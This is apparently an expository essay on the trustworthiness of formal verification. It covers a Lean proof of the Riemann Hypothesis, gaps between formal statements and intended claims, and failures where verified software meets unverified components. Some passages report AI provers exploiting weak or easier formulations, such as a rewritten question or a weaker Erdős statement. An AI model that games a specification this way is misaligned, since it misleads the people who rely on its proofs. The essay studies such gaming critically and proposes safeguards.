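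On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered Buzzard's four questions. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's definition. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file, so an error on one person's computer would have stood out. A community member had written a separate challenge file that imports only Mathlib, and both comparator and con-leche confirmed that the theorem matched it. Several checkers had accepted the export file.

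The communities included Lean's official kernel among these checkers. But *Гипотеза Римана* reports that Sutherland's log for 22 November still listed that kernel's check of the export as running. Either someone else had finished the same check sooner, or the communities meant the replay of the compiled files.

The statement also clears up the confusion over which checkers have a correctness proof. It names con-leche and con-ron, not nanoda, and says that the proof is relative to set theory. In July, Breitner had started the work that led to his checker con-leche, partly because of the bugs found in Lean's kernel that summer.

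Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong was "approximately zero", according to Xataka's account. That seems reasonable. A single file containing a false proof would have had to exploit errors in several programs, and nobody has found the strange construction this would require. The remaining doubt mainly concerns errors shared by all the checkers and the consistency of Lean's logic, which is all a theorem of this form requires of the logic. According to HeadTopics, Sutherland also used the proof to derive other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, which is further evidence that the formal statement is right.

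### Two shorter versions

The size of the original made it hard to study. ITHome reports that it took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud computer, and that only one of its files contained comments. Volunteers who tried to shrink it found that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the code. The rest developed mathematics the argument needed, much of it established theory that Mathlib lacked. Automatically removing unused code could cut the total by only about 8%, and the reduced version never compiled.

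On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released two much shorter proofs of the same five theorems. He produced them with colleagues and Claude, which wrote all of the code. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/230 the length of the original. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines and extensive documentation. Sernau said he had unfolded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications across the old file boundaries, and then packed the result up again. Some parts needed new arguments. An ordinary computer with 12 cores and 24 GB of memory can build the new proof in an hour or two if it already has a compiled copy of Mathlib.

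Rubinstein ran comparator's strictest mode on the compact edition. After five hours, comparator confirmed the five statements, and six kernels accepted the proof: two modes of Lean's own kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. His university's computers don't allow comparator's sandbox, so he ran comparator without it. Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result.

One valid proof is enough to establish a theorem, so these runs also make up for the unfinished checks of the original. They don't independently confirm the mathematical ideas, because the same company produced the short version by rewriting the long one with the same AI model. But a rewrite on this scale would probably have removed any construction that accidentally exploited a checker error. A deliberately hidden one would also be easier to find in 76,000 lines than in 17 million.

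### Understanding and recognition

A proof can be correct even if nobody understands it. Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his description of them "might make zero sense". According to Mint, he said in the same note that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He hopes to write the argument up properly.

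Other mathematicians have begun to reconstruct the argument. RH atlas' *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three stages. The first shows that certain sums over primes stay below a bound on arbitrarily distant stretches of the number line. The second shows that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would contradict this bound. The third uses a known symmetry of the zeta function to rule out nontrivial zeros with real part less than 1/2. The first stage is the hard part. For the other two, the atlas cites a separate kernel check in which the bound is an explicit hypothesis.

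Rubinstein wrote a 265-page working draft for the case of the zeta function, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical language. The draft does not fully prove any of the thirteen, so readers must still rely on the Lean code for them. Sernau's versions may make this work easier, but no mathematician had read either one in full when he released them.

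On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as "Unsolved" on its website, according to unwire.hk. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had published the proof only on his own website, so the two years had presumably not yet begun.

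## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

An accepted proof establishes a formal statement, but people usually rely on the claim they think that statement expresses. Statement fidelity is the match between the statement and that claim.

No proof checker can test whether a formal statement says what was meant, because an intention is not a formal object. If people write their intention down in Lean so that a program can compare it with the statement, that creates a second formal statement, and someone still has to judge whether it matches what they meant.

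### One specification in three versions

Suppose a customer wants a routine that sorts lists of natural numbers. Here are three specifications, each a condition on a function `f` from lists to lists:

```lean
def Ordered (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ l, (f l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

def OrderedMembers (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ l, (f l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ ∀ x, x ∈ f l ↔ x ∈ l

def OrderedPerm (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
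  ∀ l, (f l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f l).Perm l
```

`Ordered` requires only ascending order, so, as in the earlier example, a function that always returns the empty list meets it.

`OrderedMembers` adds that a number occurs in the output exactly when it occurs in the input. This excludes the empty-list function, but not one that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. If the numbers were payments, the customer would lose one of two equal payments.

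`OrderedPerm` requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with every number occurring as often as before.

| Function | `Ordered` | `OrderedMembers` | `OrderedPerm` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the empty list | Meets it | Fails | Fails |
| Sorts and drops duplicates | Meets it | Meets it | Fails |
| Tries every arrangement until one is in order | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
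| Merge sort, a standard fast method | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |

For lists of numbers, `OrderedPerm` fully determines the result, since each list has only one rearrangement in ascending order, but it doesn't limit time or memory. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> arrangements, so the function that tries them all could take 77 years at a billion per second. To exclude it, the customer would have to state a time limit, which requires a formal model of how long each operation takes.

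### Other ways for a true theorem to miss its target

A theorem is vacuous if nothing satisfies its hypotheses. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found a vacuous theorem in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. In the original problem, *N* is the smallest number of steps after which a sequence repeats. The formal version required that the sequence not repeat after any smaller number of steps. That includes zero, and every sequence repeats after zero steps, so the hypotheses contradicted each other. Anyone could prove the theorem without doing the combinatorics.

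Conventions can also change a statement's meaning. Lean's functions have to return a value for every input, so division by zero gives 0, and so does the real square root of −1. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 is 0. These conventions cause no contradiction, because the library's theorems include the necessary conditions. For example, the theorem that *a* / *b* × *b* equals *a* requires *b* not to be zero. An author who forgets the conventions might write this:

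```lean
theorem never_overdrawn (balance amount : Nat) :
    0 ≤ balance - amount := Nat.zero_le _
```

The theorem is true for every withdrawal, even one larger than the balance, because a balance of 10 minus a withdrawal of 50 is 0 here. It therefore does not prove that customers cannot withdraw more than they have, although its name suggests that it does.

A definition can be correct and still differ from what its name suggests. Mathlib's general definition of `Prime` counts −3 as a prime integer, which is standard in algebra. Using it to state Goldbach's conjecture for integers would allow 8 = 11 + (−3), so the formal statement would be weaker than the conjecture.

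A formal statement can also omit part of the problem. One problem in the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues is to prove an inequality and find when both sides are equal, but its Lean version contains only the inequality. Spelling mistakes can also go unnoticed, because with one common setting Lean treats an undeclared name as an additional variable. A misspelled name may then produce a more general statement instead of an error message.

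### Statements that look different on screen

The way a system displays a theorem can mislead even a careful reader. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), the computer scientist Robert Pollack pointed out that people read a printed version of a theorem, not the formal object that the kernel checked. A system might therefore check one statement and display another.

In HOL Light, a program can define a constant whose name is the text `0 = 1` and whose value is "true". The kernel correctly accepts the constant as a theorem, and the screen shows `0 = 1`.

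In a 2012 paper, Freek Wiedijk made Pollack's concern precise. Proof assistants can print statements and read them in. Wiedijk called a system Pollack-inconsistent if reading its own printed theorems back in can lead to a false statement. He showed that several well-known proof assistants had this defect, even though their logics were consistent as far as anyone knew. His remedy was a small change to the printing code that makes the printer read its output back in and print more detail if the result differs from the original statement.

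The comparator procedure for untrusted proofs mostly avoids the problem, because it compares exported statements instead of their printed forms. People still have to read the challenge file, which is source text that Lean translates. It therefore matters that the file imports only trusted libraries, which cannot contain misleading notation from the prover.

### How often formal statements are wrong

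The best figures on errors in formal statements come from benchmarks, which are problem sets for testing provers. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports a human audit of miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 high-school problems. About 40% of the formal statements contained an error, and most of the problems were easier than intended.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total. When a checker finds a division, for example, it tries to prove that the divisor can't be zero and reports the statement only if that proof attempt fails. The checkers reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a machine-checked certificate of the fault.

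These numbers don't give an error rate, because many of the 13 versions contain the same problems, most of the findings are only warnings, and about half of the certified faults appear to be axioms in a single benchmark, DeepSeek's ProverBench. A low count wouldn't show that a benchmark is faithful either, since automatic checkers can't detect when a correct formula states the wrong problem.

Expert auditors also make mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a linear algebra theorem as an example of a missing hypothesis, because the Lean version omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they say the theorem needs. The theorem is true without this condition. Lean has the axiom of choice, so every subspace has a complement, which is enough for the proof. The Lean version is therefore more general than the textbook exercise.

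Wrong statements can distort a prover's score in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were unprovable as written. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. The researchers also tested provers on a corrected version of another benchmark, ProofNet, and the scores fell because some of the original statements had been too easy.

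Research problems are harder to state formally. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection, led by Google DeepMind, of 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open problems. Its contributors have corrected 291 unfaithful statements. An audit of 100 statements from one fixed test set found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had slightly different meanings but were at least as hard, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. The three weaker statements matter most for gaming because a prover could get credit for solving an easier problem.

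Sometimes the error is in the informal statement itself. A question on the Erdős problems website about when the values of a polynomial are free of certain powers needed several more conditions, which people noticed only when they tried to formalise it. ProverBench contains a solution formula with two variables swapped, so even a perfect translation of it would be wrong.

It can also be hard to tell afterwards what went wrong. In late 2025 Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved Erdős problem 124. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, it exploited a formulation that was weaker than Erdős had intended. *Formal Conjectures* mentions an unintended extra hypothesis but adds that Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Both accounts could be right, because a proof can ignore an extra hypothesis and still exploit another weakness in the formulation.

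There is less evidence about specifications that AI models write for programs. VERINA, a 2025 benchmark, has 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model in its first tests, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote a sound and complete specification for about half of them. Current models are much stronger, so this figure is a poor guide to how they would do.

AI models can also review statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two models 92 problems and asked about six kinds of error in each. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. It did worst on mistakes in the original problem and on formulas that misrepresent the mathematics, and better on omitted conditions and wrong definitions.

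*Fyan* (2026) compares two AI reviewers on 300 pairs of informal and formal statements that experts had labelled as matching or not. One reviewer compares the two statements part by part, and the other simply gives a verdict. They disagreed on 67 pairs. By the experts' labels, the simple reviewer was right on 45 of these and the detailed one on 22. After the labels were checked, the detailed reviewer was right on 43 and the simple one on 24, so at least 21 labels must have changed. Anyone who measures reviewers against expert labels should first check how reliable the labels are.

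### Did OpenAI answer the Navier–Stokes question?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. A famous open question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026), OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had proved that this can happen, and released a Lean proof. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, said in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the Lean community had rechecked the proof with checkers they had built themselves. The dispute is about which question the proof answers.

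Charles Fefferman wrote the official problem description for the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. It offers four alternatives, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution:

- **A:** Without an external force, every suitable smooth initial flow stays smooth forever.
- **B:** The same holds for flows that repeat periodically in space.
- **C:** For some smooth initial flow and some smooth external force, no smooth flow continues forever.
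- **D:** The same failure occurs for flows that repeat periodically in space.

OpenAI's result establishes C and D. The theorem is that for every viscosity there is a smooth force, acting in a limited region for a limited time, that makes a fluid initially at rest blow up while its total energy stays finite. A and C could both be true, because A concerns fluids without an external force and C allows one. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) points out that the result does not settle the alternatives without a force.

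Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts were thinking of a fluid without a force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told him that the result settles the Clay Institute's problem but leaves the most important question about the equations open. Fefferman himself was "thrilled that the problem was solved", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

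Howlett describes the force as a loophole that the AI model found and exploited. But the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had deliberately worked on blowups with a force for years, and Córdoba argues that all known fluids are subject to some external force. OpenAI had also suggested A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. A search that covers several acceptable versions of a problem will tend to solve the easiest one first.

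Nine days after the announcement, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) published a theorem about why the force matters, in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*. Near the point of blowup, OpenAI's flow is exactly symmetric around an axis, and its average around that axis stays within certain limits on growth. If the force were zero, or analytic (meaning that its values in any small region determine it everywhere nearby), the flow would also be analytic at each moment before the blowup, so the symmetry would spread from the core to the surrounding region. They prove that a symmetric flow within those limits cannot blow up.

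This theorem excludes only blowups that have both features and no force. A different construction might lack one of the features, so Howlett goes too far in reporting the theorem as proof that OpenAI's method can never solve the problem without a force. Constantin and colleagues say they have not verified OpenAI's proof. Lei and Ren (2026) have since completed a readable account of the proof, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, and they claim no original contribution for it.

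Another objection is that the force is contrived. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) uses OpenAI's solution to show that, for a fluid initially at rest, every smooth force has forces arbitrarily close to it that cause blowup. The paper's measure of closeness gives little weight to sharp changes on very small scales, and the result fails under stricter measures of the same type. Forces that cause blowup are therefore less isolated than the objection suggests, but they may still look nothing like gravity or the push of a propeller.

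The Lean statement seems faithful to Fefferman's text. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI used the collection's existing statement and changed only imports, labels and notation. People still disagree about whether C captures what mathematicians wanted to know, and mathematicians didn't all want to know the same thing. C is enough for someone who wants to apply the Clay Institute's problem description, but it leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without outside help.

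### What each remedy can catch

Using definitions from a widely used library protects against errors in those definitions. Many people have proved the expected properties of Mathlib's addition, so a serious mistake would have surfaced long ago. The Riemann Hypothesis proof benefited from this because its statement was already in Mathlib. But people can still choose the wrong definition from a library, as in the example of `Prime` for integers, and new definitions haven't been tested through wide use.

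Test lemmas help check that a new definition means what was intended. Ringer and colleagues show this with patterns that describe text. The pattern `a*b` means any number of a's followed by a b. To test a formal definition of matching, one can prove that "aaab" matches `a*b` and that "ab" doesn't match `b*`. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 tests of this kind, nearly all with proofs.

A specification needs tests that check whether it accepts correct programs and rejects incorrect ones. The customer in the sorting example could ask for a proof that merge sort meets the specification and a proof that the empty-list function does not. With `Ordered`, the second proof would be impossible, which would reveal the fault. But tests only catch mistakes that somebody thought of, so a customer who never considered duplicates might have approved `OrderedMembers`.

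Provers can look for faults in a formal statement by trying to prove it, its negation or a contradiction between its hypotheses. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, and the results mostly reveal misstatements. A sudden short proof of a famous conjecture is therefore a good reason to reread the Lean file. This method is less useful if the wrong statement is about as hard to prove or disprove as the intended one, because the prover may then find nothing.

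Two people can also formalise the same idea separately and prove their versions equivalent. Ringer and colleagues connect their definition of matching to other researchers' existing theory of formal languages. Such a comparison catches a mistake that only one side made, but not a misunderstanding both sides share or an error in a definition both use.

The equivalence must also be informative. Once two theorems have been proved, proving that each implies the other is trivial, even if one is 2 + 2 = 4 and the other is Fermat's Last Theorem. A proof that two sorting specifications agree for every function `f` is useful because it also covers functions that fail them. For single theorems, the proof of equivalence should not rely on the truth of either theorem.

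All of these methods compare formal objects with each other, so a person still has to compare the statement with the intention. This works best when the statement is short. OpenAI's ten mathematical results of August 2026 filled 249 pages, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that checking the translation only requires reading twelve formal statements. The reader also has to understand the definitions in them, and the errors in miniF2F show that even elementary statements need careful reading.

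Sometimes a further theorem can remove a difficult definition from the statement. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026) verifies part of S-two, StarkWare's system for producing cryptographic evidence that a program has run to completion. It proves that if certain equations have a solution, the program has a valid run. Readers therefore have to trust a formal definition of the virtual machine that runs the program. If another theorem shows that any valid run of a particular program means that a digital signature is genuine, the two theorems together connect the equations directly to the signature, and readers no longer have to trust the definition of the machine.

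### Who should write the specification

A prover that benefits when a proof is accepted also benefits from an easier statement, which can cause trouble even if the prover is honest. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes rewrite a question into one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent.

The people who will rely on the result should therefore write the statement, or have someone with no stake in the result write it, before the search for a proof begins. For famous conjectures, a public collection such as *Formal Conjectures* can supply the statement. In 2026 mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, and formal proofs confirmed both using statements already in that collection.

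For commercial software, the supplier may be the only one who knows the system well enough to write a specification. Five of the S-two paper's seven authors work for StarkWare. The paper does not model some parts of the software, such as the code that collects messages from all the components. Its theorem explicitly assumes that this code is correct, so outsiders can at least see what they have to take on trust.

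If a supplier drafts the specification, the customer or an independent expert should approve its every definition and hypothesis. The customer can also keep a private list of faulty programs that the specification must exclude. Even a customer who can't read Lean can ask for a proof that the specification excludes a routine that drops duplicates. If the prover later finds that the specification is impossible to meet, it should report the problem and leave the correction to the customer, because a prover allowed to repair the statement could also weaken it.

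## Whether the formal model matches the running system

The last of the five premises is model fidelity, which means that the formal model behaves like the real system it represents. Proofs in pure mathematics don't depend on this premise, but proofs about software and hardware do. A theorem about an operating system describes a mathematical model, while crashes and leaks happen in a physical computer.

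Every model leaves something out, since a complete description of a computer would have to include even the temperature of each transistor. An omission matters only if it can affect whether the running system has the property stated in the theorem.

Suppose an engineer models a cinema's booking system with a single step that checks whether a seat is free and, if so, sells it. She can easily prove that the system never sells a seat twice. To serve more customers at once, the real server carries out the check and the sale separately:

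1. Anna's request finds seat 12 free.
2. Ben's request finds seat 12 free.
3. The server sells seat 12 to Anna.
4. The server sells seat 12 to Ben.

The proof is valid, but this sequence cannot occur in the model.

*Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) describes a gap between the protocol and the code in ZooKeeper, a program that helps groups of servers agree on shared data. For speed, ZooKeeper uses several concurrent operations to carry out a step that is indivisible in the protocol. A proof about the protocol cannot reveal errors that arise when these operations overlap. The researchers also inspected the specifications of other projects, including MongoDB and etcd, and concluded that such gaps are common.

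A model can also idealise the hardware. To protect a secret number *x* from attackers who measure power consumption, some chips split it into a random mask *m* and the difference *x* − *m*, modulo some number *q*. If every mask is equally likely, so is every difference, and an attacker who sees only the difference learns nothing about *x*.

Iskander and Kirah (2026), in *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof*, prove theorems about this masking technique in Lean and examine what happens if the masks are not equally likely. In the encryption standard ML-KEM, the modulus *q* is 3,329. A 12-bit random number generator produces 4,096 different values, so reducing them modulo 3,329 makes each mask from 0 to 766 twice as likely as each of the others. An attacker who sees a difference of 0 knows that the secret equals the mask. If all secrets were equally likely before, each secret below 767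 is now twice as likely as each larger one. A chip can avoid this by discarding values of 3,329 or more and drawing again, but a proof that assumes equally likely masks doesn't show whether the chip does so.

### What seL4's proofs assume

seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating system kernel that does little more than divide memory and processor time among programs and pass messages between them. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, described a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code meet an abstract specification. The original proof took about 20 person-years, according to Ringer and colleagues, and by 2014 the specifications and proofs had reached 480,000 lines.

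The project publishes a list of what the proofs take for granted, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The list has changed since the original proof:

| Part of the system | Original proof | Current proof |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | Trusted | An automatic tool verifies their output on some processor types |
| Assembly code | About 600 lines trusted | About 340 lines trusted on ARM processors |
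| Boot code | Trusted | About 1,200 lines trusted |
| Management of caches and address translation | Trusted | Trusted, with the conditions stated in formal logic |
| Hardware | Trusted | Trusted |

The compiler is the largest item removed from the list, but the tool that compares the machine code with the C code relies partly on the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, which the project considers less reliable than Isabelle. The reduction in assembly code is harder to interpret. An older edition of the list by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gave a figure of 600 lines of assembly without naming a processor type, so that figure and the newer one may not cover the same code.

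seL4's developers once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct down to an executable specification, but the current proof begins only after the kernel has started. According to a reply in the forum thread *Which code is verified?*, the verification tools process much of the start-up code without anyone having proved anything about it, so the fact that a file has passed through these tools does not show that it has been verified. Some properties also hold only on certain processors and in certain configurations, according to seL4's page on its proofs.

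Applying the proof to a real machine also assumes that devices such as network cards, which can write to memory without going through the processor, are absent or behave properly. The model contains no such devices, so a faulty one could overwrite the kernel without contradicting any theorem. The developers say that the drivers for these devices must be verified.

The proof also makes the less obvious assumption that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. The kernel's own reads and writes go through virtual memory, the mechanism that gives each program its own view of the computer's memory. The developers proved a list of conditions that should ensure normal behavior, but Isabelle could not check whether the list was complete.

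seL4's developers also assume that Isabelle's logic is consistent and that it checked the proof correctly. They consider both much less likely to cause trouble than the assumptions about the machine.

### A leak that the model cannot show

seL4 also has a proof of confidentiality, meaning that secrets do not leak between programs. This proof assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can flow. The developers say openly that this is false, because the model leaves out timing.

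An attacker can exploit timing through the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data:

1. A spy program fills the cache with its own data.
2. The kernel switches to another program, which looks up an entry in a table. A secret determines which entry it needs.
3. The entry displaces some of the spy's data from the cache.
4. The spy runs again and measures how long it takes to read each piece of its data. A slow read shows which part of the cache the other program used, and this reveals something about the secret.

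In the model, the spy reads the same values whatever the secret is, and reading takes no time. Two runs with different secrets therefore look identical to the spy, but on a real computer the spy can tell them apart with a clock.

If the kernel manages the cache correctly, the cache affects only speed, so a model that leaves it out can still support the proof that the kernel meets its specification. The same model can be too crude for another theorem, such as one about timing. Adding time to the model would require knowing how long each operation takes, which processor manuals generally don't specify in enough detail.

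### Random tests of C compilers

seL4's developers check the compiler's output. The alternative is to prove the compiler itself correct. CompCert, a C compiler by the computer scientist Xavier Leroy, comes with a Rocq proof that the compiled program behaves like its source code.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing 11 compilers, including CompCert, with random programs. Their generator, Csmith, writes programs that each print a number calculated from the final values of their variables. The researchers compiled the same program with several compilers and compared the numbers. Correct compilers can disagree when the C standard leaves a program's behavior open, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behavior and any dependence on 52 kinds of unspecified behavior.

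When the numbers differed, a majority vote indicated which compiler was wrong. The vote could fail if several compilers made the same mistake, as some of Knight and Leveson's missile programs did. But Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

They reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. CompCert had six wrong-code bugs in its front end, which nobody had verified at the time. One of them affected this function:

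```c
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, so −1 is always smaller and the function should return 1. The code CompCert generated returned 0.

Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. To reserve memory for a function, CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432. The real instruction has only 16 bits for this number, so the number cannot go below −32,768. The formal model had no such limit, so the proof did not hold for the real processor. The assembler, which turns written instructions into binary code, caught the mistake.

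All the other compilers had bugs in the middle stages, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster. CompCert's middle stages are verified, and Yang and colleagues found no bugs there in about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence for the proof, because they designed Csmith to find bugs in these stages. It doesn't cover features that Csmith left out, such as floating-point numbers and recursion.

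Researchers later found similar bugs around CompCert's verified core. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions that CompCert printed a rarely used instruction incorrectly, and that its formal description of two placeholder instructions omitted that they overwrite certain registers (storage cells in the processor).

When verified code is linked to other software, its behavior can contradict the theorems proved about it. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) gives an example in which Rocq code calls a function *f* written in OCaml. Rocq assumes that a function always returns the same result for the same input, so it can prove that two calls of *f* with the same input give equal results. If *f* is a counter that goes up with every call, the results differ when the program runs. CompCert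 also calls OCaml code, for example to decide which variables to keep in registers, but its proof doesn't assume that the answers are correct.

Developers can also replace an unverified part with a verified one. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe such a change at Framatome, which compiles its reactor protection software with CompCert. This software copies many small blocks of data, and an unverified part of CompCert translated each copy into processor instructions. They wrote a replacement for that part and proved it correct. To make the software faster, they also added a routine that merges neighbouring copies. They didn't verify that routine, but a verified checker examines each change it makes.

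### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

A distributed system is a group of computers that cooperate by exchanging messages. Proofs about such systems need a model of the network and often of the disks. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues searched for bugs in the verified research prototypes IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar for more than eight months. IronFleet and Verdi keep identical copies of data on several servers. Chapar is meant to ensure that nobody sees an effect before its cause, such as a reply before the question.

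The researchers read the code, ran it with simulated network and disk faults, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |

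Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but Chapar's servers sent updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one, so a user might see a reply but not the question it answered. Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee holds if the network has the properties stated in the formal model. That is true, but the theorem didn't protect users whose network lacked those properties.

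Verdi's recovery code deleted the old copy of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data. Another failure occurred in code that Rocq had generated from a verified function. If a server came back after missing more than 500,000 requests, a recursive function on another server overflowed the stack and crashed that server. Rocq does not limit recursion depth, so the proof could not reveal the problem.

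One of IronFleet's bugs was in the program that ran the verification. If the underlying solver crashed, this program could report success for any input, including code that asserted `False`. Such a false result came from an incomplete check, not from an error in the model.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues reviewed a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They caution against comparing the total bug counts of verified and unverified systems, since the unverified ones had many more features and users.

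### An attack on lean-zip

In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written along with its proofs. The test exposed the memory error in Lean's runtime. Gopinathan later reduced the Collatz "disproof" to a small proof of `False`.

Gopinathan explains in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* that he removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent. He suspected the agent might give up early if it knew the code was verified. For about 19 hours, Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that generate test inputs automatically. It also wrote 48 malicious files by hand.

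The same unchecked number could trigger both the runtime error and the failure of the library's unverified archive reader. A ZIP archive includes a size field for each compressed file. The archive reader requested that many bytes without checking whether the archive was that large. A 156-byte archive with a listed size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash.

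If the archive instead specified a size of 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes, the request triggered the error in the runtime. The runtime added 24 bytes for its own bookkeeping, so the total exceeded the largest 64-bit number and wrapped around to 23. The runtime therefore reserved only 23 bytes and could then write far more data than would fit. A fix was pending when Gopinathan published his account.

The theorem about compressing and decompressing does not protect against these attacks, because it covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker can write an archive by hand. Checking the archive's stated size would have blocked both attacks on lean-zip, but the error in Lean's runtime would still have endangered other Lean programs.

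### Where the failures occurred

None of these studies found verified code that violated its own theorem. Most of the errors occurred where verified code exchanges data with other software, or where a formal description was wrong or incomplete. Verdi did crash inside a verified function, but the cause was a memory limit that the proof did not cover.

The compiler and distributed-system studies support this pattern best, because the researchers looked for errors in the verified parts. Gopinathan's test is weaker evidence of the value of proofs, because his tools mainly detect crashes and memory errors, and Lean, like Java, prevents most memory errors even in programs without a correctness proof.

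Fonseca and colleagues conclude that only a small part of the trusted computing base caused the bugs they found. The interface components typically had only a few hundred lines. But they did not look for bugs in the operating system or hardware, so the study can't show that such bugs are rare. Their testing toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they built it after finding those bugs, so it might do worse on new ones.

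When time is limited, the interfaces are the best place to start testing a verified system, because they are short and the main proof doesn't cover them.

### From an application to a chip

Extending the proofs to lower layers also reduces the number of unverified interfaces. Hickey attempted this with AI agents in his five-week project, from application code through a compiler and a small operating system to a chip with a processor based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. The verified compiler has 5,067 lines of Lean, and the operating system and its applications have 11,001.

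Engineers usually describe a chip in a language such as Verilog. Design software then translates the description into a netlist, which lists the individual logic gates and their connections. Lean's kernel checks only part of this process:

| Link | Checked by |
|---|---|
| From the specification to circuit descriptions generated in Lean | Lean's kernel |
| From these descriptions to the Verilog that the design software reads | An equivalence check with a SAT solver |
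| From the Verilog to the netlist | A miter and another equivalence check with a SAT solver |

A miter is a test circuit that feeds the same inputs into two versions of a design and outputs 1 if their results differ. If no input can produce a 1, the two versions agree. The SAT-based checks use Yosys, an open-source program for chip design, so relying on them means trusting Yosys and the way it reads Verilog. Hickey could not use Lean's kernel for these links because no public program could translate arbitrary Verilog into Lean. Three different AI agents built the project's three checkers, which disagreed twice and had to be reconciled.

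Much of the chip's design also has no proof. In the version that Hickey submitted on 10 August, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, which each store one bit, came from circuit descriptions generated and checked in Lean. The other 614 came from Verilog that AI agents had written directly. In Hickey's later revision, the agent-written part includes the processor core. The equivalence checks show that the gates match the agents' Verilog, but they don't by themselves show that this Verilog carries out instructions the way the compiler's proof assumes.

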